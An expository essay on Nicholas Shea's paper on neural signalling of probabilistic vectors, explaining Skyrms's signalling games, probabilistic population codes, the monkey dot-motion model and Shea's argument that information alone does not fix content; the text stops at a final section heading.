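# Nicholas Shea on Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors

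## Skyrms's theory of signals and the question Shea asked

Nicholas Shea's *Neural Signalling of Probabilistic Vectors* (2014) is a philosophy paper about what it takes for activity in a brain to represent a probability distribution. Shea, then at King's College London, first gave it as a talk in 2012, in a symposium on signalling within the organism at the Philosophy of Science Association's meeting in San Diego. Several of the speakers asked how well the theory of communication in Brian Skyrms's 2010 book *Signals* applies to signalling inside a single body. Shea's test case was a neuroscientific model of how monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. He has since set out his general view in the book *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018).

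Philosophers distinguish a representation's content, which is how it represents the world, from its vehicle, which is the physical state that carries the content. Content can be accurate or inaccurate. A fuel gauge stuck at "full", for example, has inaccurate content once the car has used some fuel. Winning and Bechtel (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind*, take the term "vehicle" from Daniel Dennett and give ink on a page and electricity in a wire as examples. In a brain, the obvious candidate for a vehicle is a pattern of firing across many neurons.

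Many physical states carry information without seeming to represent anything. Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more probable given smoke than it is in general. A state carries correlational information about a condition whenever the condition's probability given the state differs from its overall probability. A sunburnt neck carries such information about yesterday's weather, but nobody would call the neck inaccurate if the burn came from a sunlamp. Skyrms and Shea disagree about what, if anything, a state needs beyond such correlations to have content.

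### The signalling game

Skyrms's theory builds on David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis wanted to show how signs could have meaning by convention. Planer and Godfrey-Smith recount in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (2020) that he started from cases like Paul Revere's lantern code ("one if by land, two if by sea").

In the general version, the world is in one of several states, determined by chance. A sender sees the state and sends one of several signals. A receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. In the simplest games, exactly one act is right for each state, and both players get a payoff of one if the receiver chooses it and zero otherwise. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Sender-Receiver Systems Within and Between Organisms*, describes this as a division of labour in which the sender serves as the receiver's eyes and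 the receiver as the sender's hands.

The signals have no meaning at the outset. The sender has a rule for which signal to send in each state, and the receiver has a rule for which act to perform in response to each signal. The meaning is conventional in the sense that the players would do equally well if both swapped the two lantern codes. A successful pair of rules persists because neither player can do better by changing only their own rule (a Nash equilibrium).

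Lewis assumed that his players were rational and knew that the others were too. Skyrms replaced their reasoning with natural selection or trial-and-error learning, so the players can be birds, bacteria or cells. Under selection, a strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the average and shrinks when it is below.

Skyrms (2008), in a draft of *Signals*, describes learning with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, holding balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has one urn for each signal, holding balls that stand for acts. When a state comes up, the sender draws a ball from that state's urn and sends that signal. The receiver then draws an act from the signal's urn. If the act suits the state, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the urn it came from. At first the players succeed only by luck, but each success makes the same choices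 a little more likely next time. With two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, this process provably ends in perfect signalling with probability one.

In other games, perfect signalling may not evolve. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, a chapter of the finished book, Skyrms withdraws his earlier claim that the emergence of meaning is a "moral certainty". If one state occurs 90 per cent of the time, a receiver who ignores every signal and always does the act suited to that state is right 90 per cent of the time, and a population can get stuck there with no information passing. With three equally likely states, 4.7 per cent of one set of simulations ended in partial pooling, where the sender uses a single signal for two of the states.

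So payoffs strongly affect which signals end up carrying which information, but Skyrms leaves them out of his definition of a signal's content.

### The informational content vector

Skyrms defines content by what a signal does to the probabilities of states, which makes Bayes' rule the natural place to begin. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, explains the definition with alarm calls, and his four states will do here: an eagle nearby, a leopard, a snake, or no predator. Suppose all four are equally likely. Each then has a prior probability (its probability before any call) of 0.25. Suppose also that a monkey gives a certain call on 80 per cent of the occasions when there is an eagle, 40 per cent when there is a leopard, and 20 per cent in each of the other two states. These figures are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the evidence given each state. Bayes' rule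 combines priors and likelihoods into posteriors, the probabilities of the states once the evidence is in. For a state $S_i$ and a signal $M$:

$$P(S_i \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid S_i)\,P(S_i)}{P(M)}$$

The call occurs 40 per cent of the time overall, so the posterior probability of the eagle is 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.4, or 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.25 for the leopard and 0.125 each for the snake and no predator.

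The informational content vector records how far the signal has moved each state from its prior to its posterior. Its entry for state $S_i$ is:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(S_i \mid M)}{P(S_i)}$$

An entry of 1 means that the signal doubles the state's probability, 0 means that the signal does not change it, and −1 means that the signal halves it. The call above therefore has the vector (1, 0, −1, −1).

A monkey might give another call only when there is a leopard. This call raises the leopard's probability from 0.25 to 1, a fourfold increase, and lowers the other probabilities to zero. Its vector is (−∞, 2, −∞, −∞), where minus infinity is Skyrms's entry for a state that the signal excludes. Skyrms calls this special case propositional content. It can be put into words by listing the states that remain, such as "leopard" or, for another signal, "leopard or snake". The eagle-ish call has no propositional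 content in this sense because it excludes nothing, though it still gives a monkey reason to look up.

Skyrms distinguishes a signal's content from the amount of information it carries, which is a single number, the average of the vector's entries weighted by the posteriors. The mixed call carries a quarter of a bit and the leopard call two bits. A third call that favoured snakes exactly as the mixed call favours eagles would also carry a quarter of a bit, but its vector and the sensible response to it would be different.

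The entries also depend on the prior probabilities. If leopards had been present only one time in sixteen, the leopard-only call would have had a 4 in its vector instead of a 2, although the probabilities after the call would be the same. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, prefer to list the posterior probabilities, so that the mixed call becomes (0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125) and the leopard call (0, 1, 0, 0). The drawback is that a signal that changes no probabilities still gets a list, so they have to stipulate that it has no informational content. The choice matters little for Shea's purposes, because anyone who knows the priors can convert one list into the other. Frameworks of this general kind are still the standard way to describe what signals carry, as LaCroix notes in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals* (2025).

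### Two claims, and how far Skyrms meant them

One of the two claims Shea takes from the book is that simple signals can have probabilistic contents. Sentences are a familiar way to represent probabilities, with separate parts for the event and the number, as in "a 60 per cent chance of rain". An alarm call has no such parts. Skyrms proposes that a single undivided signal can still have a whole spread of probabilities as its content, and that philosophers missed this because they considered only contents that rule states in or out.

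The other claim is that facts about information suffice for content. The probabilities of the states and of the players' strategies determine the vector, and on Skyrms's view no further question about the signal's meaning remains. Shea quotes Skyrms as writing, "There is no mystery about the meaning of signals." Skyrms did not argue the point at length. Cedric Paternotte complained in a review of *Signals* that Skyrms introduces this account of meaning but never discusses its philosophical implications.

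By Shea's account, Skyrms grants that complex thinkers may also have a mental sort of meaning, and that some signals have teleosemantic meaning. Teleosemantics is the theory that a representation gets its content from the useful behaviour it has prompted. On this theory, a vervet monkey's call means "snake" because running for the trees on hearing it has helped when snakes were there, even if most of the calls are false alarms. Skyrms treats both kinds of meaning as optional additions where they apply. The 2008 draft also accommodates mental language, since a sender's intention to communicate can serve as the "state" in a game, and a receiver's conclusion about that intention as the "act". Shea disputes Skyrms's claim that signals have a substantive kind of content even without any of this.

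Birch points out that under Skyrms's definition no signal, neural or otherwise, can have a false propositional content. This is a problem because content is supposed to be the sort of thing that can be inaccurate. For a call to exclude every state but "leopard", it must never occur without a leopard. But vervets sometimes give their leopard call on seeing a cheetah. After even one such call, the vector's entry for "cheetah" is no longer minus infinity, so the call lacks the content that would have made it false.

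Probabilistic contents leave only slightly more room for error. A call can assign a low probability to the state that actually obtains, but the probabilities can't be wrong, because they come from the actual frequencies. Skyrms's signals therefore can't be badly calibrated in the way a weather forecaster can.

Skyrms later partly moved away from the position Shea argued against in 2012. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, accept that the content of a signal can differ from the information it carries. Their best example is a predatory female firefly that copies the mating flash of another genus and eats the males that respond. The flash carries the information that the sender is either a willing mate or a hungry predator, but they take its content to be "willing mate", because that is what it conveys in the encounters where sender and receiver want the same thing.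 So the players' interests help to fix content, at least propositional content.

### From signals to neurons

The sender-receiver picture fits the inside of an organism fairly well in one respect, since eyes can detect, muscles can act, and the two have to coordinate. Godfrey-Smith adds that conflicts of interest, which make signalling between animals unstable, are much less of a problem within one body. But in a brain, each stage of processing uses activity in earlier stages, and it is often hard to say where the sender stops and the signal begins.

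The signals in Shea's case are patterns of firing. A neuron's tuning curve is its average firing rate as a function of the stimulus. A motion-sensitive neuron might fire most when dots drift at 45 degrees, less at neighbouring angles, and not at all for directions more than 120 degrees to either side. One such neuron doesn't reliably indicate direction, because a middling rate could come from motion on either side of its peak, and the rate varies from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same. A population code addresses this by using many neurons with different preferred directions. On the standard interpretation, their joint firing pattern represents the single most likely direction, and a weighted sum of the firing rates recovers it.

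A single direction leaves out how sure the animal should be. According to the Bayesian brain hypothesis, nervous systems handle uncertainty roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, combining noisy evidence with prior expectations to reach something close to the posterior. In stronger versions of the hypothesis, the brain represents the probabilities themselves, while in weaker ones it only behaves as if it did.

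Shea's monkey model is of the ambitious sort, in which one pattern of firing represents a probability for every possible direction of motion. The pattern correlates with such a distribution, but also with many other things, including the light on the retina and the eye movement the monkey is about to make. Shea asked what makes the pattern represent the distribution rather than any of these other things. He accepts Skyrms's claim that simple signals can have probabilistic contents, and thinks the neuroscience makes a strong case for it. But he rejects Skyrms's claim that information suffices to give them those contents, because which of the many correlations counts as content depends on how later processing uses the pattern to produce successful behaviour.

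## How firing rates can encode a probability distribution

Behavioural evidence that brains take account of uncertainty came before neural evidence. Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003), in *Inference and Computation with Population Codes*, give as a compelling example a 2002 experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks. Four people used sight, touch or both to judge the height of a virtual raised bar, about 55 millimetres tall. Robotic devices pushed back against the finger and thumb, and dots seen in depth showed the bar's surface. Ernst and Banks could scatter the dots in depth to make sight less reliable without changing what the fingers felt.

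Suppose that each sense gives an estimate of the height, with its own independent, bell-shaped noise. The combined estimate with the lowest variance is then a weighted average, in which each sense's weight is proportional to one over its variance. With $V$ for vision and $H$ for touch (the "haptic" sense):

$$\hat S = w_V \hat S_V + w_H \hat S_H, \qquad w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_H^2}, \qquad w_H = 1 - w_V$$

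If touch has four times the variance of sight, sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. The combined estimate is more reliable than the estimate from either sense alone, because its inverse variance is the sum of theirs.

Ernst and Banks first measured how well people could tell heights apart by sight alone and by touch alone. The smallest difference people could see was about half the smallest they could feel when the dots were clean, but more than twice as large when the dots were noisiest. The rule therefore predicts that the weight on sight falls from about 0.8 to about 0.15 as the noise increases. To find the weights people actually used, the experimenters presented bars whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 millimetres, which nobody noticed, and found which ordinary bar seemed equally tall. The weights were close to the predictions. Because the noise changed at random from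 trial to trial, people must have set the weights afresh within the second that each bar was there.

Shea describes this as a model in which people represent two normal distributions, with separate variables for the mean and variance of each. The behaviour alone shows only that the brain is sensitive to how reliable each sense is at the moment. Ernst and Banks pointed out that the brain need not calculate a variance. If some neurons respond to seen heights and others to felt heights, multiplying the two profiles of activity point by point would put the peak in roughly the right place.

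### One value or a whole distribution

On the older reading of population codes, which Pouget and colleagues call the standard model, the neurons' firing rates together encode a single value. They illustrate it with crickets, which have four neurons that respond to the direction of an air current, such as one made by an approaching predator. To decode the direction, a scientist can draw an arrow for each neuron in its preferred direction, with a length proportional to its firing rate, and add the arrows up. The sum typically points within a few degrees of the true direction. More refined methods account for noise in the firing, and some calculate a full posterior, but only as a step in the scientist's calculation of a single best value.

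This leaves out uncertainty that doesn't come from noise in the neurons. When a long bar slides behind a small hole, infinitely many motions would produce the same image. A version of this ambiguity affects every neuron in the visual cortex, because each responds to only a small patch of the scene. If the neurons had no noise at all, one could read off with certainty whatever their firing encoded, whether a single value or a distribution. But if it encoded a distribution, one would still not know how the bar was moving.

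The width of a distribution also seems to affect what people see. A striped pattern appears to move more slowly when its contrast is low. Pouget and colleagues explain this by a prior expectation of slow movement, which matches measurements from films of natural scenes. Low contrast makes the evidence vaguer, so the prior pulls the estimate further down. The evidence peaks at about the true speed whatever the contrast, so a brain that kept only the peak would not experience the illusion. They concede that the example is not conclusive proof.

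### How adding spikes multiplies probabilities

In 2006 Wei Ji Ma and colleagues proposed a code that gets its probabilities from the noise. Let $f_i(s)$ be the tuning curve of neuron $i$, here the average number of spikes it fires in a short window when the stimulus is $s$. Suppose that the spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, for which the variance equals the mean, and that each neuron's noise is independent of the others'. The probability of a whole pattern of counts $\mathbf r$ is then a product over neurons:

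$$P(\mathbf r \mid s) = \prod_i \frac{e^{-f_i(s)} f_i(s)^{r_i}}{r_i!}$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into sums:

$$\log P(\mathbf r \mid s) = \sum_i r_i \log f_i(s) \; - \; \sum_i f_i(s) \; - \; \sum_i \log r_i!$$

The last sum doesn't depend on the stimulus. Neither does the middle one, provided that the tuning curves cover the range evenly, so that the population fires the same total on average whatever the stimulus. With a flat prior, Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

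$$p(s \mid \mathbf r) \propto \exp\big(\mathbf h(s) \cdot \mathbf r\big), \qquad h_i(s) = \log f_i(s)$$

This is a probabilistic population code. The dot product multiplies each neuron's count by its weight for the stimulus $s$ and adds up the results. Since the weights differ for each $s$, one set of counts gives a value for every possible stimulus.

The logarithm of the probability is linear in the firing rates, up to a normalising constant. To get the probabilities themselves, one has to exponentiate and then rescale so that they sum to one. Shea writes of generating the distribution from a linear combination of firing rates, but for this code that is true only of the logarithms. It is nearly true of the probabilities in a scheme that Charles Anderson proposed in 1994 and that Pouget and colleagues describe. In that scheme, each neuron contributes a fixed distribution, and the decoded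 distribution is the average of these, weighted by firing rate.

An example with two neurons and two directions of motion shows how the code works. Neuron A fires 20 spikes on average for rightward motion and 10 for leftward, and neuron B does the reverse. Each spike from A is twice as probable under rightward motion, so it doubles the odds on rightward, and each spike from B halves them. The two neurons' averages add up to 30 spikes for either direction, so this sum cancels when the directions are compared. If A fires 16 spikes and B fires 12 in one time window, the net effect is four doublings, or odds of 16 to 1 on rightward. In a second window, counts of 13 and 11 give odds of 4 to 1.

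| | Spikes from A | Spikes from B | A's share of the spikes | Odds on rightward | Probability of rightward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First window | 16 | 12 | 57% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Second window | 13 | 11 | 54% | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Both together | 29 | 23 | 56% | 64 to 1 | 98% |

Bayes' rule combines two independent pieces of evidence by multiplying the odds, and 16 times 4 is 64. Adding the spikes gives the same answer, so a neuron can multiply probabilities by adding up the spikes it receives.

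The table also shows why a neuron's firing rate is not the probability of its preferred direction, a reading that Shea calls natural but mistaken. Between the first row and the last, A's share of the spikes goes down slightly while the probability of rightward motion goes up. A's count alone doesn't determine the probability either, since counts of 12 and 8 would also have given 16 to 1. Shea explains that neurons with other preferred directions carry much of the information. When two directions are very similar, these neurons carry nearly all the information for telling them apart. A neuron's tuning curve is flat at its peak, which is at its preferred direction, so its rate hardly changes if the direction shifts by a degree. Pouget and colleagues show that the best weight for a neuron at this peak is zero in this task.

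With many neurons and a continuous stimulus, the same sum produces a curve. Suppose the tuning curves are bell-shaped and all have the same width $\sigma$. The logarithm of a bell curve is an upside-down parabola, so each spike adds a parabola centred on the preferred value of the neuron that fired it. The total is also an upside-down parabola, so the posterior is a bell curve. Its centre is the average preferred value over all the spikes, and its variance is $\sigma^2$ divided by the number of spikes. With a tuning width of 20 degrees, 100 spikes give a posterior with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and 400 spikes give one of 1 degree.

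The inverse-variance rule now follows directly. If neurons tuned to seen height fire 40 spikes and equally selective neurons tuned to felt height fire 10, the visual variance is a quarter of the haptic one. Because the spike counts already reflect the variances, adding the two patterns neuron by neuron gives a peak that weights sight by 0.8 and touch by 0.2, as in the case above, without a separate step to compute the variances.

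Later neurons can add spikes without a separate signal about the contrast of an image. Raising the contrast scales up the responses of neurons in visual cortex without changing the width of their tuning. In the two-neuron case, that would raise A's averages from 20 and 10 to, say, 40 and 20. The ratio is still two to one, so each spike still doubles the odds. Other operations are harder in this code. Haefner, Savin and colleagues (2024), in *How does the brain compute with probabilities?*, point out that summing probabilities over an irrelevant variable requires non-linear operations, such as dividing each neuron's activity by that of the population.

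### From moving dots to an eye movement

Jeffrey Beck, Ma and others used this code in 2008 to model the monkey task that Shea's argument relies on. In the task, some of the dots in a cloud move in the same direction while the rest move at random, and the monkey earns a reward by moving its eyes in that direction. The model has three stages.

The first is the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex with many motion-sensitive neurons. The pattern of firing in MT at each moment encodes a probability distribution over directions, given only the motion at that moment. This distribution is broad because a brief glimpse of mostly random dots is poor evidence.

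The second stage is the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which is involved in planning eye movements. Neurons in LIP add up the spikes arriving from MT over time, just as the last row of the table adds up the two windows. The pattern in LIP therefore encodes a distribution based on everything the monkey has seen so far, and this distribution narrows as the spikes accumulate.

The third stage is the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to control eye movements. Here the model has to turn the distribution into a single action. It uses an attractor network, in which connections among the neurons push any noisy pattern towards the nearest of a set of smooth hills of activity. Pouget and colleagues explain that such a network can settle with its hill very close to the most likely value. The final hill has a fixed height, so it retains the peak of the distribution but not the width.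 Losing the width does no harm here, since the eyes can only go to one place.

Shea adds a condition that the model doesn't need. He writes that LIP neurons can accumulate the evidence by simple addition provided that the firing of individual neurons is Poisson-like and uncorrelated. Beck and colleagues showed that addition works for arbitrary correlations between neurons, as long as the variability is Poisson-like in a broader sense: the log-probability must be linear in the spike counts, with weights that stay the same when responses get stronger or weaker. Correlations only change what the weights are. If $\mathbf f'(s)$ lists the slopes of the tuning curves and $\Sigma(s)$ is the matrix of the neurons' variances and covariances, the weights satisfy:

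$$\mathbf h'(s) = \Sigma(s)^{-1}\, \mathbf f'(s)$$

For independent Poisson neurons, this reduces to $f_i'(s)/f_i(s)$, the slope of the log tuning curve, so the weights used earlier are a special case. The noise in successive windows does have to be independent, because otherwise the second window partly repeats the evidence of the first. The correction matters because cortical neurons are correlated, and Shea's version of the model would not apply to them.

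Pouget and colleagues note that a cloud of random dots actually contains motion in many directions. A broad pattern of activity in MT might therefore encode the amount of motion in each direction, rather than the probability that each is the single true direction. The monkey's reward depends on a single direction, which is a reason to prefer Beck's reading, but that reason comes from the task and not from the firing pattern.

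The narrowing continuous distributions came from simulated neurons, though Shea's summary could leave readers thinking they were recorded in monkeys. The monkey data came from recordings of one LIP neuron at a time while the animals chose between a few fixed directions, with 45 neurons recorded in the two-choice task. The results were consistent with the model, but the test was qualitative. Because the neurons were recorded on different trials, the data can't show what the whole population was doing on any one trial. And with only two directions, a distribution is just one number, since the probability of left is one minus the probability of right. Shea does say that the analysis was meant to decide between probabilistic coding in general and the one-value model, not between different probabilistic codes.

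Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, later used high-density probes to record between 54 and 203 LIP neurons at once in each of eight sessions with two monkeys. The monkeys judged whether dots were moving left or right and answered when they were ready. A weighted sum of the neurons' activity gave a single signal that drifted in the direction of the evidence while fluctuating randomly, much as a running total of noisy evidence should. Earlier studies had averaged over many trials, which removes the fluctuations and leaves a smooth ramp.

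This supports the accumulation stage of Beck's model. The model fits particularly well with the finding that a set of weights chosen to predict the monkey's choice from activity 450 milliseconds after the motion began worked nearly as well at neighbouring times. A code in which LIP simply adds up spikes needs this stability so that later stages can keep using the same weights. However, some neurons within LIP itself appeared to carry the momentary evidence, which the model assigns to MT.

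The recordings don't settle whether LIP encodes a probability. One would expect a single running total if the population encoded the odds between left and right, but also if it held a tally that triggers an eye movement at some threshold. Steinemann and colleagues also found that the signal climbed even when there was no coherent motion, which they attribute to urgency that grows with time. So the height of the signal alone can't be the probability of a direction. A later stage might compare the neurons for the two directions, which would cancel out an urgency signal common to both.

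### Rival codes

In a probabilistic population code, activity in each short time window represents the whole distribution, and stronger firing means more certainty. Sampling codes spread the distribution over time. At each moment, the activity represents one possible state of the world, drawn at random from the posterior, so more probable states appear more often. If rightward motion had a probability of 94 per cent, the activity would represent rightward motion in about sixteen of every seventeen samples and leftward motion in the other. Variability in firing therefore directly expresses uncertainty, but later stages of processing can estimate that uncertainty only after enough samples have accumulated.

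In a third family, distributed distributional codes, each neuron fires at the average of its tuning curve, weighted by the posterior. If the probability of rightward is 94 per cent, neuron A from the example would fire at 0.94 × 20 + 0.06 × 10, or 19.4 spikes, and at even odds it would fire 15. The firing rate is therefore a straight-line function of the probability. Expected values, such as the expected reward of an action, are easy to compute from these codes because they are weighted sums of the firing rates.

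In principle, these codes predict different effects when uncertainty grows. A population code of Ma's kind should show a lower hill of activity, a distributed distributional code a wider one, and a sampling code more variable firing. Pouget and colleagues already had evidence for each of the first two codes. Lowering the contrast of an image lowers the hill without widening it. But when two patterns of dots slide across each other, MT neurons respond with roughly the average of their responses to each pattern, as expected if firing rates average over a distribution with two peaks.

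The sampling prediction has had mixed results. Haefner and colleagues mention an unpublished analysis of many MT neurons in which variability was no higher when the stimulus's velocity was more ambiguous. But in 2022 Balázs Ujfalussy and Gergő Orbán compared all three codes in the rat hippocampus, using activity that represents positions ahead of the animal's current one, and their results favoured sampling.

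Both results depend on an assumption about which quantity the probabilities describe. Experimenters usually assume it is the one they vary, such as orientation or direction. Neurons in primary visual cortex keep the same tuning width as contrast changes, which seems to rule out the idea that they sample orientation, since greater certainty at higher contrast should narrow the tuning. But if the neurons sample the intensities of small image patches, the constant width is about what one would expect. Haefner and colleagues cite a 2018 result that such a sampling model looks like a probabilistic population code when read as a code for orientation. So two codes that seemed to compete can both describe the same activity, one in terms of image patches and the other in terms of orientation. This makes it hard to determine what the neurons represent from their firing pattern alone.

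Haefner's paper came out of an adversarial collaboration, in which proponents of the different codes worked out a common notation and reviewed the same evidence. In September 2024 they reported that there was "still no consensus" on how neural activity represents uncertain beliefs, and that few studies had compared several codes directly. They also left open the possibility that there is no general code, because a flexible network could learn a different way of handling uncertainty for each task.

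## Why Shea holds that information alone does not fix content

Even if researchers could record every neuron in LIP at once, they would find that the firing correlated with many things. It would correlate with the light on the retina and the coming eye movement. Shea also lists firing in MT and the superior colliculus, and the light crossing the space between the screen and the animal. Less reliably, the pattern carries information about how many dots are moving together and the total area of the dots moving in each direction. Yet Beck and colleagues assigned LIP only one content, the probability distribution over directions of motion.

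The firing correlates with that distribution, but it also correlates with the single most likely direction, which is what LIP represents on the older, one-value reading. So the first correlation couldn't have been their whole reason, and they argued partly from the task. A brain that calculates with distributions could judge noisy motion about as well as the evidence allows, and the monkeys come close to doing so.

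Shea generalizes this reasoning into a rule that information counts as content only if the animal's reliance on it helps explain how the animal earns its rewards. Reward also explains why the mechanism exists, because the monkeys learned the task for juice and learning kept whatever internal arrangement earned them more of it.

### The argument against Skyrms

Shea sets out the view he rejects as two premises and a conclusion:

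- P1: The probabilities of world states, and of the sender's and receiver's strategies, fully determine all the information a signal carries.
- P2: One or more of the kinds of information that a signal carries fully determine its content.
- C: So those probabilities fully determine the signal's content.

Shea accepts P1 for the neural case and rejects C, so he has to reject P2. The argument is valid, but it depends entirely on his reason for rejecting C, and the list of correlations isn't a sufficient reason. C allows the receiver's strategies to help determine content, and in the brain these correspond to how later stages respond to LIP. Could those responses select the content without any appeal to reward?

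They do narrow the possible contents. Adding up MT's spikes makes sense if the spikes encode log-probabilities, but it is hard to see what the sum would mean if they stood for patterns of light on the retina. But adding them would also make sense if they encoded the amount of motion in each direction. The earlier reason for preferring probabilities to that reading was that the monkey's reward depends on a single direction, which is a fact about payoffs.

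Shea and colleagues separate dispositions from payoffs more sharply with a case in which a sender uses a different signal for each state and the receiver responds to each signal with the worst possible act. The signals carry the same information as they would if the receiver always chose the best act. The receiver's dispositions are also perfectly regular, but they don't show that one set of acts is successful and the other disastrous.

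A defender of C could reply that the signals have the same content in both systems and that one receiver acts badly on it. That seems reasonable, since a pilot who misreads an altimeter doesn't change what it indicates. Also, Beck and colleagues may have used the monkeys' success only as evidence of what LIP represents, not as part of what makes LIP represent it. Shea draws the same distinction about efficient coding in later replies to his critics. He says that knowing what a system is good at encoding may help researchers work out what it represents, but does not make it represent that.

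So Shea needs a further premise, missing from P1, P2 and C, that content has to explain why behaviour succeeds. Someone who only wants to predict where the monkey will look can do it from dispositions alone. I think the premise fairly describes what Beck and colleagues were doing, but Skyrms never committed himself to it.

### Success and the system as a whole

If content has to explain success, it can't be mostly inaccurate. MT's firing correlates a little with the eye movement that will earn the reward, so one could propose that MT, LIP and the colliculus all represent that movement, with MT doing so very inaccurately. Shea objects that misrepresenting the rewarded direction wouldn't help to explain how the monkey finds it. If MT instead represents the evidence at each moment, it does so fairly accurately, and the rest of the mechanism makes sense.

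The distributions in the brain needn't match the objectively correct ones, but Shea says that in this case the departures come from noise and other random processes, not systematic error. A general rule that allowed only random error would be too strict, because the expectation of slow movement leads to systematic errors at low contrast and yet may improve judgements on average. Success over the whole range of situations seems to be the better test.

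Shea also departs from the usual form of teleosemantics, in which a representation gets its content from its consumer, the mechanism that uses it. On that view, LIP would be the consumer of MT's signals and the colliculus the consumer of LIP's. Shea instead bases content on the function of the whole system. LIP's addition leads to a juice reward only because MT's firing correlates with motion and the colliculus turns the total into an eye movement, so each stage relies on the others' relations to the world. For the same reason, he says the three-stage computation is not a straightforward example of a Skyrms game.

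### Probability or expected reward?

The rule has a problem in the experiment that inspired it. A correct answer earned the same reward in every direction, so the direction most likely to be correct also had the highest expected reward (probability times the size of the reward). If the probability of rightward motion is 0.8 and a correct answer in either direction earns one drop of juice, the expected reward is 0.8 drops for looking right and 0.2 for looking left. If a correct leftward answer earned five drops, the expected reward for looking left would rise to 1 drop, and the monkey should look left even though the dots are probably moving right.

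Only experiments with unequal rewards can distinguish the two readings. Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher had reported in 1999 that relative rewards strongly affect firing in LIP, and Shea says the prevailing view over the next decade was that LIP neurons encode reward. He concludes that Beck's distribution may actually be one of expected rewards. In a footnote, he adds that Marvin Leathers and Carl Olson found in 2012 that LIP responded more strongly to cues for bad outcomes as those outcomes became more important. Expected reward falls in such cases, so the firing seemed to track salience instead.

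Shea leaves open whether LIP firing represents probabilities or expected reward. His case against Skyrms would hold either way, because the firing carries information about both and something else has to determine which one it represents. His case for probabilistic content depends more on the answer. If LIP represents expected reward, one can't recover the probabilities from it without also knowing the rewards, and the clearest example of a represented probability distribution would be the earlier one, in MT.

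### Rival contents and linear decodability

A more general objection is that several incompatible assignments of content might explain the monkey's success and fit the internal processing equally well, which would leave content worryingly indeterminate. Shea replies that he knows of no good argument that such rivals will always exist, and that experiments seem able to settle disputes between neural coding theories.

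He also limits the rivals by requiring a fairly direct link between vehicle and content. Beck's probabilities meet this requirement, he says, because they are linearly decodable, meaning that a linear combination of firing rates recovers them. Without a limit like this, a clever enough decoder could extract the direction of motion from the light receptors in the eye, and the retina would count as representing much of what the visual cortex does. Really having a content would then be no different from being describable as if one had it.

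Linear decodability doesn't exclude the rivals that matter most here, though. By Shea's own account, a weighted sum of firing rates also recovers the single direction of the one-value model. Nor does it separate probability from expected reward. In the population code, the log-probability of a direction $s$ is a weighted sum of the spike counts $\mathbf r$, plus a constant. If $R(s)$ is the reward for a correct answer in direction $s$, then:

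$$\log\big[p(s \mid \mathbf r)\,R(s)\big] = \mathbf h(s)\cdot\mathbf r + \log R(s) + \text{constant}$$

When the rewards are fixed, the extra term is another constant for each direction, so a decoder can read either quantity with the same weights.

Shea's example doesn't quite meet his own standard, because only the logarithms of the probabilities are linear in the firing rates. The extra step from logarithms to probabilities seems small enough to allow, but Shea doesn't say how much looser than linear the link can be before a vehicle no longer carries the content.

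### Functional content

In their 2017 paper, Shea and colleagues distinguish two kinds of content that a signal can have, and no longer treat information and payoffs as rival accounts of content. A signal's informational content is the list of posterior probabilities. Its functional content measures how much each state of the world helps keep the signal's use stable. A signal has functional content only at an equilibrium that a selection process maintains.

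They measure this against a baseline, the average payoff from the best single act the receiver could perform if it ignored all signals. When sender and receiver get the same payoffs and the receiver always responds to signal $M$ with act $A$, the entry for state $S_i$ is:

$$x_i = P(S_i \mid M)\,\max\big(0,\; v(A, S_i) - \bar v\big)$$

Here $v(A, S_i)$ is the payoff from the act in that state and $\bar v$ is the baseline. Dividing the entries by their total makes them sum to one, as probabilities do, but each entry is a share of the benefit.

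One of their cases has three equally likely states but only two signals:

| | Act 1 | Act 2 | Act 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| State 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.67 | 4 |

At the best equilibrium, the sender uses the first signal for states 1 and 2 and the second for state 3. The receiver responds to the first signal with act 1 and to the second with act 3. The informational content of the first signal is (0.5, 0.5, 0), that is, "state 1 or state 2".

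Without signals, the receiver's best choice is act 3, so the baseline payoff is 4. Act 1 yields 7 in state 1, which is 3 above the baseline, and 4 in state 2, which equals the baseline. The functional content is therefore (1, 0, 0), or "state 1".

A small change to the table answers the earlier question about dispositions, at least for this kind of content. If the payoff for act 1 in state 2 rises from 4 to 5, the baseline is still 4, both players still do best by following the same rules, and every probability stays the same. But the first signal's functional content becomes (0.75, 0.25, 0), or "state 1 or state 2", so changing the payoffs has changed the content without changing the information or the dispositions.

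In the original case, the signals' functional content depends heavily on the choice of baseline. A receiver that ignored signals would perform act 3 and get nothing in state 2, so the first signal raises its payoff by 4 there, almost as much as the 5 it adds in state 1. Comparing payoffs state by state would therefore give state 2 nearly half the credit. It would also leave the second signal with no functional content, because the receiver performs act 3 in state 3 anyway. Shea and colleagues say that their formula isn't final, and this case supports them.

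Shea and colleagues want functional content mainly because it can be false. In a courtship game, high-quality males always send a costly signal and low-quality males sometimes do. Half of the males who send it are high-quality, so the signal rules nothing out. But females gain only from mating with high-quality males, so the functional content is "high quality", and the signal is false when a low-quality male sends it. Shea and colleagues call this their first case of false content, but by their own definition the two-signal case already has it, since the sender also uses the "state 1" signal in state 2.

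### The 2018 condition and Egan's objection

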